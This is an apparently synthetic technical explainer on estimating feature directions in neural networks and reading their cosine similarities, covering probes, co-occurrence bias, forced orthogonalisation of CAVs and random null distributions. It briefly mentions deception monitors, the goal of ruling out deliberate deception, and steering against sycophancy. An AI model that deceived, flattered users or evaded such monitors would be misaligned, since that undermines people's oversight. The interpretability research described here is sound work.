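# Measuring the orthogonality of neural network features with sampled cosine similarity

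## Features, directions and the three cosines that get measured

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms people can follow. Each layer of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, and much of this research assumes that properties of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or a beard in a photograph, correspond to directions in the space of such lists. To find out whether a network keeps two properties apart, researchers often estimate the two directions from a sample of inputs and compute the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near zero means the directions are nearly perpendicular. Some papers go further and call the two properties separate, independent or disentangled, which are different claims.

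### Activation vectors and feature directions

The $d$ numbers that a layer produces for one input form its activation vector, a point in $d$-dimensional space. In a large language model $d$ typically runs to thousands. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions:

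$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its feature activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present on this input. The features are almost certainly complicated, non-linear functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature activations to the activation vector, is linear.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that aren't directions.

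Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. An example in their survey shows why the feature must be specified. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while those trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% accuracy. The cosine between two feature directions also depends on how the features are defined.

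### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more than two and let their directions overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that one active feature looks like a slight activation of the features it overlaps.

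How much harm an overlap does depends on which features occur together, as well as on the angle between their directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features that are never negative. Their directions lie in a plane, 120° apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only one feature is active, reading along the other two directions gives negative numbers, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes them, so recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when nothing is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

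The formal definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that every feature in the set overlap at least one other, and that some decoder still be able to recover the features' values to a stated accuracy. Cosines provide information only about the overlap.

The features of a real network are not known in advance, and researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second model that learns to reconstruct each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which is usually much larger than $d$. Shi and colleagues call the learned components "latents" rather than "features" because it is an open question whether they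 match anything the network itself uses.

### The cosine, and three things it can compare

For two vectors $u$ and $v$ the cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Take $u = (1, 2, 2)$, $v = (2, 2, 1)$ and $w = (2, 1, -2)$, each of length 3. The dot product of $u$ and $v$ is $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$, so their cosine is $8/9$, or about 0.89, and the angle between them is roughly 27°. The dot product of $u$ and $w$ is $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$, so they are orthogonal. Doubling a vector doesn't change the cosine. Reversing it flips the sign, which is why many papers report absolute values.

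The formula doesn't specify what the vectors represent. With a sample of $n$ inputs, there are at least three choices, and papers call the result "cosine similarity" for all of them.

| Name used here | Vectors compared | Length | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction cosine | The directions of two features | $d$ | Does the layer write the two features along overlapping lines? |
| Feature-activation cosine | Two features' activations, listed input by input | $n$ | Do the two features tend to be active on the same inputs? |
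| Input cosine | The activation vectors of two inputs | $d$ | Does the layer give different inputs similar overall vectors? |

The direction cosine is the main subject here. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) applies it to image models, averaging the absolute cosine between directions after centring them within each concept. Cosines were consistently lower between directions from different concepts than between directions from the same concept, such as red and blue within colour. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of synthetic data for sparse autoencoders, measures superposition by taking each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averaging these values. An average of zero means that all features are orthogonal.

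The feature-activation cosine can be quite different for the same pair. If the features "past tense" and "names a speaker" are active on exactly the same sentences in a sample of news reports, and equally strongly, their feature-activation cosine is 1, even if their directions are at right angles. A different sample would change that number even though the network stayed the same. Conversely, "written in French" and "written in German" may never be active together, which makes their feature-activation cosine zero, but their directions could overlap heavily because both carry something like "not English". Training can link the two quantities, though their definitions do not guarantee it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists recording which words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and found that it gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so that "December"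 helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

Of the three cosines, the input cosine is the least direct evidence about features. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the final hidden states of different prompts to test whether they become closer to orthogonal in later layers. They did not, and the average cosine varied little from layer to layer, at around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model.

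A high cosine between inputs does not show that Pythia keeps its features less separate, because it can come entirely from a component that all inputs share. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the first coordinate of every activation vector and writes two features along the second and third. An input with only the first feature gives $(10, 1, 0)$, and an input with only the second gives $(10, 0, 1)$. The cosine between these two vectors is $100/101$, or 0.99, but the cosine between the two feature directions is zero.

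### Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent

Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. Correlation and independence describe quantities that vary from input to input. Two such quantities are uncorrelated if they have no linear trend with each other, and independent if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities for the other. Knill (2011) connects the geometry to the statistics in *Lecture 12*: the correlation between two quantities is the cosine between their lists of values, after subtracting each list's mean. Independence is much stronger than zero correlation, because it requires every function of one quantity to be uncorrelated with every function of the other.

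Subtracting the means matters because the raw cosine between two independent features depends on how common they are. If two on/off features occur independently, each on 30% of inputs, then 1,000 inputs should include about 300 with the first feature, 300 with the second and 90 with both. The dot product of the two lists is then 90, each list has length $\sqrt{300}$, and the cosine is $90/300 = 0.3$. In general, if each feature is present with probability $p$, the expected dot product over $n$ inputs is $np^2$ and the expected squared lengths are $np$, so the raw cosine over a large sample is about $p$. Common features therefore look more related than rare ones, even though every pair is independent. Centring removes this effect because the average product and the product of the means are both $p^2$, so their difference is zero.

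A raw cosine of exactly zero can be a sign of dependence. If activations are never negative, as in most sparse autoencoders, the dot product is zero only when the two features are never active together, so seeing one rules out the other. Knill's example lists $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ are orthogonal, but after centring their correlation is −0.5.

Centring does not close the gap between uncorrelated and independent. Let $X$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let $Y = X^2$. Over one round of the three values, the lists are $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, with dot product $-1 + 0 + 1 = 0$. Subtracting the mean of $Y$, which is $2/3$, leaves $(1/3, -2/3, 1/3)$, and its dot product with $X$ is still zero. So the cosine is zero and the correlation is zero, yet $X$ fixes $Y$ completely. The rises and falls of $Y$ cancel on either side of zero, and a linear measure cannot detect them.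 (For a pair of strictly on/off features this cannot happen, since there zero correlation does imply independence. Most feature activations are graded.)

Statistical independence, in either sense, concerns feature activations. A direction cosine involves no probabilities, so it cannot by itself establish statistical independence. Nor does it test linear independence, which means that no vector in a set is a linear combination of the others. Even two directions with a cosine of 0.98 are linearly independent. The terms still get mixed up. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) treated direction cosines close to zero as the mark of "independent" features when checking whether a sparse autoencoder had found distinct kinds of reasoning step. The cosines came out near 1.0 under every configuration, too uniform to help in choosing between sets of categories, and the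 researchers switched to a measure based on what the categories mean.

### Disentanglement

Disentanglement is an even looser term, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that it has no widely agreed definition. In the strict sense, which that paper traces to Bengio and colleagues, changing one coordinate of the representation corresponds to changing one factor behind the data while the other factors stay fixed. Later criteria also require that each factor occupy only one coordinate and that the representation keep the relevant information about all the factors. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) concludes that the factors then lie along the coordinate axes, which are orthogonal.

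Other authors don't require factors to align with the coordinate axes. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) counts a representation as disentangled if it encodes the factors orthogonally, and as "abstract" if the encoding is also linear and the directions are approximately orthogonal. It argues that individual neurons have no special status, because a linear decoder can isolate a factor just as well when the factor is spread over many of them. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) notes that "factorized" is also used inconsistently. Some authors treat it as a synonym for "disentangled", while others reserve it for representations with one factor per coordinate.

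A representation can be disentangled in the looser sense but not in the strict one. Shi and colleagues start with two features stored on two neurons, one each, and rotate the arrangement by 45°. Every neuron now responds to both features, so the strict sense fails. The directions are still at right angles, no information has been lost, and the looser sense holds. Since rotating a space leaves every cosine in it unchanged, no direction cosine can show that a representation is disentangled in the strict sense.

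An even weaker usage appears in *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that make their decisions through a layer of human-readable concepts. It defines "dictionary disentanglement" as one minus the average cosine between a sparse autoencoder's directions, counting negative cosines as zero. *CBM-Bench* describes the score as a diagnostic of geometric redundancy and rightly warns against taking it as a direct measure of whether the concepts mean anything, though the name encourages that reading.

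### Reading, monitoring and editing

In practice, researchers want to read or change one feature without interference from the others. A monitor for deception, for example, should not give a higher reading just because the text is crime fiction. Steering, which edits a model by adding a feature direction to its activations, should leave the other features unchanged. The lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) trace the work on superposition to a more ambitious version of this goal. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model, to have some assurance that it would never, for instance, deliberately deceive.

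Orthogonality bears on both through the same dot products. Suppose one reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a probe vector $b_i$. The result is

$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

and every term in the sum is leakage from another feature. Adding an amount $s$ of direction $a_j$ to the activations shifts the reading of feature $i$ by $s\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$. If every direction has length 1 and serves as its own probe, these leakage terms are the direction cosines. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bound the total in that case: with at most $k$ features active, none stronger than 1, and all cosines smaller than $\mu$ in size, the reading errs by less than $k\mu$. Twenty active features with overlaps below 0.01 give an error below 0.2.

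However, a network can read a feature with a probe that points in a different direction from the one it writes the feature along. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose their directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. The probe $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy one, and the probe $(0, 1.25)$ does the reverse, so both features can be read perfectly despite the overlap. Clean reading requires each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. Garg and colleagues prove that every feature can still be readable when all the feature directions point almost the same way as one another and all the probes point almost the same way as one another. This construction needs long vectors. If directions and probes all have length 1, then as the permitted reading error shrinks to zero, each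 probe must line up with its own feature's direction, and different features must become orthogonal.

Reading a feature cleanly also doesn't show that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues separate the two claims because a classifier can find a property in the activations that has no effect on the output, and only an intervention can show whether it has one. In sparse autoencoders, the encoder weights, which detect a feature, often differ from the decoder weights, which write it back, and researchers have disagreed over which are the "true" feature direction. According to Garg and colleagues, the distinction between directions and probes resolves this, because the encoder weights are probe vectors and the decoder weights are feature directions. The two sets can therefore have different cosines without either being wrong.

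## How feature directions are estimated from sampled activations

Researchers can't read a feature's direction directly from a trained network, so they estimate it from a sample of inputs. Most methods need inputs labeled by whether they have the feature. Some methods estimate the feature direction, while others estimate a probe. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's direction and its probe can be almost orthogonal.

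### Difference in means and the Pattern-CAV

The simplest estimator averages the activation vectors of the inputs with the feature, averages those of the inputs without it, and subtracts:

$$\hat a = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

Whatever is equally common in both groups cancels. The method involves no optimisation and has no settings to tune.

Research on image models calls the estimated direction of a human-labelled concept a concept activation vector, or CAV, and usually takes it from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the Pattern-CAV, which reverses the regression. A classifier predicts the label $t$ from the activations, whereas the Pattern-CAV predicts each coordinate of the activation vector from the label and collects the slopes:

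$$\hat a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

For yes/no labels, the regression estimate equals the difference in means, $\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$, where $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$ are the mean activations on inputs with and without the feature. Let $t$ be 1 for inputs with the feature and 0 for the rest, and let $p$ be the share of inputs with the feature. The covariance is $p(1-p)(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-})$ and the variance of $t$ is $p(1-p)$, so dividing cancels the factor $p(1-p)$. The regression form is useful mainly for graded labels, such as a person's age.

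### Classifier weights

A linear classifier looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for inputs with the feature and low for the rest. Support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression do this with different penalties for errors. In each case $w$ is a probe. If the activations in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best choice is

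$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-})$$

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses this covariance-corrected difference alongside the plain difference in means and logistic regression.

The correction can change the vector's direction substantially. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The group means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so the second channel contains no information about the group. But the two channels share some noise, and the best classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. The second channel gets the larger weight because it helps cancel the noise in the first, which raises the correlation between readout and label from 0.83 to 0.92. The difference in means is $(3, 0)$. Its cosine with the classifier weights is $1/\sqrt{5}$,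 or 0.45, so two standard estimates of the same feature are 63° apart.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the corresponding pattern from a single probe, by multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix of the data. In this case, the result is a multiple of $(1, 0)$. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in language models, where logistic regression misses the truth direction if statements also vary in another feature whose direction isn't orthogonal to it. Differences in means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's outputs.

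Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on pairs of images they made with and without a concept, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion. They treated the change in activations between the paired images as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, on three datasets, the Pattern-CAV had the higher cosine with the true direction, while support vector machine weights better separated images with the concept from those without it. This comparison somewhat favours the Pattern-CAV because the true direction is itself a difference between activations. In a second test without that bias, they retrained VGG16 to ignore the timestamp direction. The share of the model's decision attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the Pattern-CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with classifier weights. In two other networks, no method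 lowered that share by more than three points. Pahde and colleagues still consider classifier weights the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present.

The strength of the classifier's penalty on large weights matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of $w$. Along each principal component of the activations (the perpendicular axes along which they vary without correlation), the weight is

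$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}}{\operatorname{var} + \lambda/n}$$

where $\operatorname{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the label, $\operatorname{var}$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of inputs. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a trace of covariance. With a very large penalty the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for yes/no labels gives the difference in means again. Ridge regression therefore runs continuously from one kind of estimate to the other.

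Emneby and colleagues compared ridge probes with directions optimised for the effect of editing them. In a toy transformer, the model encoded the information in a plane. The unpenalised probe predicted the target best, but its plane was up to 89.8° away from the optimised one, and editing along it barely changed the output. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the angle was 28.9° and the edits worked. In the language model Llama-2-7B, edits along an unpenalised probe for a person's birth year did no better than no edit, while edits along a ridge probe roughly halved the error. The edits worked best at an intermediate penalty, so the pure covariance direction wasn't ideal either.

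The estimators often agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression weights with differences in means in two language models. The average cosine between the two directions for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. Classifier weights can be less repeatable than differences in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated a direction twice from separate halves of its English topics. In one model, the cosine between the two estimates was 0.86 when both used differences in means and 0.52 when both used logistic regression.

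Sparse autoencoders estimate feature directions without labels. Each column of the decoder's weight matrix serves as one direction, and researchers then have to work out what it stands for.

### How co-occurring features tilt the estimates

Labelled features rarely occur independently of one another. Suppose a layer writes two features along orthogonal directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1:

$$h = z_1 u + z_2 v + \text{noise}$$

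Each of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, the correlation between them is $\varphi$, and the noise is unrelated to either. Among inputs with $z_1 = 1$ the average of $z_2$ is $\varphi$, and among those with $z_1 = -1$ it is $-\varphi$. In a large sample the two differences in means are therefore

$$\hat a_1 = 2u + 2\varphi v, \qquad \hat a_2 = 2v + 2\varphi u$$

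Their dot product is $8\varphi$ and each has squared length $4(1 + \varphi^2)$, so

$$\cos(\hat a_1, \hat a_2) = \frac{2\varphi}{1 + \varphi^2}$$

At $\varphi = 0.5$, when the two labels agree on three inputs out of four, the cosine between the estimated directions is 0.8, although the features are exactly orthogonal in the network. Each estimate is fairly close to the true direction, with a cosine of 0.89, but both tilt 27° towards each other, which leaves only 37° between them. More data won't help, because these are the values for an infinitely large sample.

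Least-squares regression of each label on the activations behaves differently. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the weights for the first feature are proportional to

$$(1 - \varphi^2 + \sigma^2)\,u + \varphi\sigma^2\,v$$

and those for the second have $u$ and $v$ exchanged. As the noise vanishes, the second term disappears and the regression recovers $u$ and $v$. As the noise grows, the weights approach the differences in means.

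| Correlation of labels | Inputs on which labels agree | Cosine, difference in means | Cosine, regression with $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Cosine, regression with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

All of these numbers are for a network with perfectly orthogonal features. A ridge penalty has the same effect as extra noise, since it adds $\lambda/n$ to $\sigma^2$ in the formula. With little noise and $\varphi = 0.5$, a researcher could get almost any cosine between 0 and 0.8 by changing the penalty. The values in the last column change slowly at first, which fits a finding in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) that probes identified known concepts consistently until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.5, then got worse.

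Correlated features tilt the estimated direction of a rare feature more than that of a common one. Suppose 5% of photographs show a necktie, half show men, and 94% of the neckties are on men. The two labels have a correlation of only 0.2, but men appear in 94% of the photographs with neckties and 48% of the rest. The difference in means for "necktie" therefore includes 0.46 units of the "man" direction for every unit of the "necktie" direction. If the two features' true directions are orthogonal and the layer represents them with equal strength, the cosine between the estimated directions is 0.5.

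Co-occurrence can also make overlapping features look separate. If the true directions have cosine $c$, the numerator for the differences in means becomes $c(1 + \varphi^2) + 2\varphi$. This is zero when $c = 0.8$ and $\varphi = -0.5$, so two heavily overlapping features that tend not to occur together would appear orthogonal. Regression does not prevent this kind of error, because it recovers $u$ and $v$ only when they are orthogonal. The "cat" and "happy" directions described earlier have a cosine of 0.6, but their noise-free probes have a cosine of −0.6.

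Holding the other feature fixed corrects the difference in means. Among inputs with $z_2 = 1$, the mean activations for the two values of $z_1$ differ by exactly $2u$. Similarly, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends using only images from one class to find the direction of a confounding mark, since otherwise the Pattern-CAV mixes the mark with the concepts that define the class. Balancing the sample so that $\varphi = 0$ also works. So does regressing the activations on all labels at once, which in this model gives $u$ and $v$ unless the correlation is perfect. None of these methods corrects for unlabelled co-occurring features.

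### Concept cosines in CelebA and FunnyBirds

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, use the cosines between CAVs to measure how entangled a network's concepts are, and read a value near zero as a sign of "orthogonality and independence". They give each concept in a set $\mathcal{C}$ a score, which is one minus its mean absolute cosine with all the others:

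$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}| - 1} \sum_{j \neq i} \lvert \cos(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) \rvert$$

A score of 1 means the concept is orthogonal to every other concept. Because the score is an average, a severe overlap with one concept hardly lowers it. In a set of 40 concepts, a concept that shares its direction with one other and is orthogonal to the remaining 38 still scores 0.97.

Their main dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, to recognise blond hair, and computed a Pattern-CAV for each attribute in the last convolutional layer. They then compared the matrix of cosines between these directions with the matrix of label correlations. Both matrices contained the same two blocks of attributes, one common in photographs of women and the other in photographs of men. "Smiling", "high cheekbones"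 and "mouth slightly open", which often occur together, had very similar directions, while "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely occur together, had opposing ones.

For yes/no labels, the Pattern-CAV is the difference in means, so correlations between attributes would produce these blocks in the cosine matrix even if the network stored all 40 attributes orthogonally. The network may also have learned overlapping directions from the same correlations. Erogullari and colleagues mention both explanations, but the cosine matrix is not enough to distinguish them.

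They also introduced a correlation into FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, using a version with 50 classes and five variable body parts. Birds with a given beak had one particular tail 70% of the time and each of two other tails 15% of the time. The results were similar to those for CelebA. But the correlation was present both in the birds used to train the network and in those used to compute the CAVs, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations either. One could separate them by computing new CAVs for the same network from birds whose beaks and tails vary independently, since any overlap that disappeared would have come from the sample.

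### Forcing the directions apart

To reduce the overlap, Erogullari and colleagues adjust the CAVs after the network has been trained. They minimise the Pattern-CAV's own error plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert CC^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1 so that $CC^{\top}$ contains their cosines. $I$ is the identity matrix, which $CC^{\top}$ would equal if every pair of CAVs were orthogonal. A further weight $\beta$ can strengthen the penalty for chosen pairs. The network itself stays the same.

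After 300 rounds of optimisation, the CAVs were nearly or completely orthogonal in both networks on both datasets. To check that the CAVs still represented their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. In most runs the average AUROC rose at first, then settled slightly below where it started. The change varied by concept. In VGG16 on CelebA, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". They also varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave both high orthogonality and a high AUROC, while much larger values made the AUROC collapse.

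A high AUROC shows that orthogonal classifiers exist, but not that the network stores the concepts orthogonally. For example, the "cat" and "happy" directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the orthogonal probes $(3, -1)$ and $(1, 3)$ still both have a perfect AUROC, because the first outputs 3 or 4 when "cat" is present and 0 or 1 when it is absent, and the second does the same for "happy".

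The penalty can move the CAVs towards the true directions or away from them, depending on the angle between the true directions. In the model with orthogonal $u$ and $v$, rotating the two tilted differences in means apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers $u$ and $v$ exactly. With "cat" and "happy", the same rotation makes correct directions incorrect. The method therefore assumes the orthogonality that a researcher might want to test.

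Steering provides better evidence, because adding a wrong direction has side effects. Adding $(3, -1)$ to the activations adds 3.75 units of "cat" and removes 1.25 units of "happy". Erogullari and colleagues steered a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image and generates a new one from the edited code. Adding the ordinary "necktie" CAV produced neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. Adding the orthogonalised CAV produced neckties with much less of either. This suggests that co-occurrence had tilted the ordinary CAV, though the evidence is a set of example images. The images also can't rule out an overcorrection, since removing "moustache" from a face without one would be hard to see.

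Their last experiment measured how removing a direction affects accuracy. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond CelebA images and 0.5% of the others, so that VGG16 would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without. Then they removed the timestamp direction from the activations and tested the network on clean images and on images that all had timestamps. Removing the ordinary CAV raised accuracy slightly on the timestamped images but greatly reduced it on the clean ones. With the orthogonalised CAV ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 100$), the network did well on both.

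The label-correlation model could explain the drop. Timestamps were 80 times as common on blond images as on the others, so the difference in means for "timestamp" would include a large "blond hair" component, and removing it would remove information the classifier needs. Computing the CAV within one class, as the reproducibility study recommends, would avoid most of this without forcing the CAVs to be orthogonal. However, Erogullari and colleagues compared their method only with the ordinary Pattern-CAV. *ICON decomposition* (2026) similarly argues that orthogonalising CAVs afterwards treats a symptom, and that the cause is estimating each concept separately from the others that occur with it.

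## What cosine chance alone produces

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions picked at random are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is not by itself evidence that a network keeps two features apart. Interpreting a measured cosine requires a null distribution, which is the range of cosines expected between unrelated directions.

### Two random directions

The simplest null distribution treats every direction in the space as equally likely. The cosine $z$ between two such directions has density

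$$f(z) \propto (1 - z^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le z \le 1$$

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely. As $d$ grows, the density concentrates around zero. The mean is zero because reversing one vector flips the sign of the cosine. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis and scale the second vector to length 1, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$.

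For $d = 4096$, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.031 of zero, which puts the angle between 88.2° and 91.8°. If a researcher counted two directions as orthogonal whenever their absolute cosine was below 0.1, only about one random pair in seven billion would not count as orthogonal.

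Near-orthogonality is thus weak evidence that training pushed two features apart, because randomly chosen directions would also be nearly orthogonal. A single cosine is informative mainly when it is far from zero. Over many pairs, cosines consistently smaller in magnitude than $1/\sqrt{d}$ would also be informative, since chance does not produce them.

The same calculation can help detect alignment. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied search models that turn each passage into a vector, typically of 768 numbers. They asked whether the direction from human-written passages to machine-written versions of them lines up with the direction from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. They took cosines above 0.108, which is three standard deviations in 768 dimensions, as a sign of unusually strong alignment.

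### Effective dimension

Real activations are anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more along some directions than others. Estimated feature directions are anisotropic too. If a large sample of inputs is split into two groups at random, the difference between the groups' mean activations is meaningless, but it is more likely to point along the directions in which the activations vary most, because its covariance matrix is proportional to that of the activations.

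Let $x$ and $y$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a fixed $y$, the dot product $x \cdot y$ has variance $y^{\top}\Sigma y$, and the average of this over $y$ is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both vectors have a squared length of about $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about

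$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}, \qquad P = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}$$

The quantity $P$ is the participation ratio, one measure of effective dimension. If $k$ perpendicular directions share the variance equally and the others have none, $P$ equals $k$. It reaches $d$ only when the variance is the same in every direction.

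With 4096 dimensions but an effective dimension $P$ of 50, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 0.14, nine times the isotropic value. Even a single direction with 10% of the variance lowers $P$ to 98 and raises the standard deviation to 0.10 if the other 4095 share the rest equally.

Anisotropy makes a large cosine less surprising and a very small one somewhat more surprising. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero if $P = 4096$, but only about two if $P = 50$, where about 3% of unrelated pairs would exceed it in size. A cosine below 0.01 in size occurs by chance in 48% of pairs if $P = 4096$, but in only 6% if $P = 50$.

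One can also estimate the effective dimension from the cosines. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) found that after whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions, the cosines between embeddings had mean zero and variance $1/d$. It notes that the variance should be larger without whitening, and that the inverse of this variance then gives an effective dimension. This works only if the vectors average to zero, because a shared component shifts the whole distribution of cosines away from zero.

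### Null distributions built from the data

The isotropic null ignores anisotropy, so several researchers have built other nulls from the activations. The choice of null can matter a lot. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three nulls for a steering direction meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user's mistakes). The direction was a difference in means over 128 pairs of prompts. For each null, they drew 320 random directions and computed the cosine of each with the steering direction.

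The directions in the first set were isotropic, so they could point anywhere. Luo and colleagues restricted the second set to the top eight principal components of the activations. For the third set, they took the 128 differences between paired activation vectors, reversed the sign of each with probability one half, and averaged them again.

| Null | What it preserves | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of cosines at 0.5 or above | A cosine of 0.3, in standard deviations |
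|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | The number of dimensions | 0.014 | 0% | 21 |
| Top eight principal components | The subspace where activations vary most | 0.34 | 7.8% | 0.9 |
| Sign-randomised pairs | The inputs, their pairing and the estimator | 0.58 | 25.3% | 0.5 |

The second value is close to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, the standard deviation expected if the steering direction lay entirely within those eight components. Roughly nine tenths of the direction's squared length must therefore lie within them.

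The sign-randomised null is so wide because its draws contain much of the steering direction itself. Take the extreme case in which all 128 differences are identical. However many of them one reverses, the average still lies along the same line, so its cosine with the original is 1 or −1 (unless the reversals cancel exactly). Only the length reveals the randomisation, since the new average is typically about a tenth as long, and the cosine discards length. In general, if $\delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1, the standard deviation is approximately

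$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\delta_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}}$$

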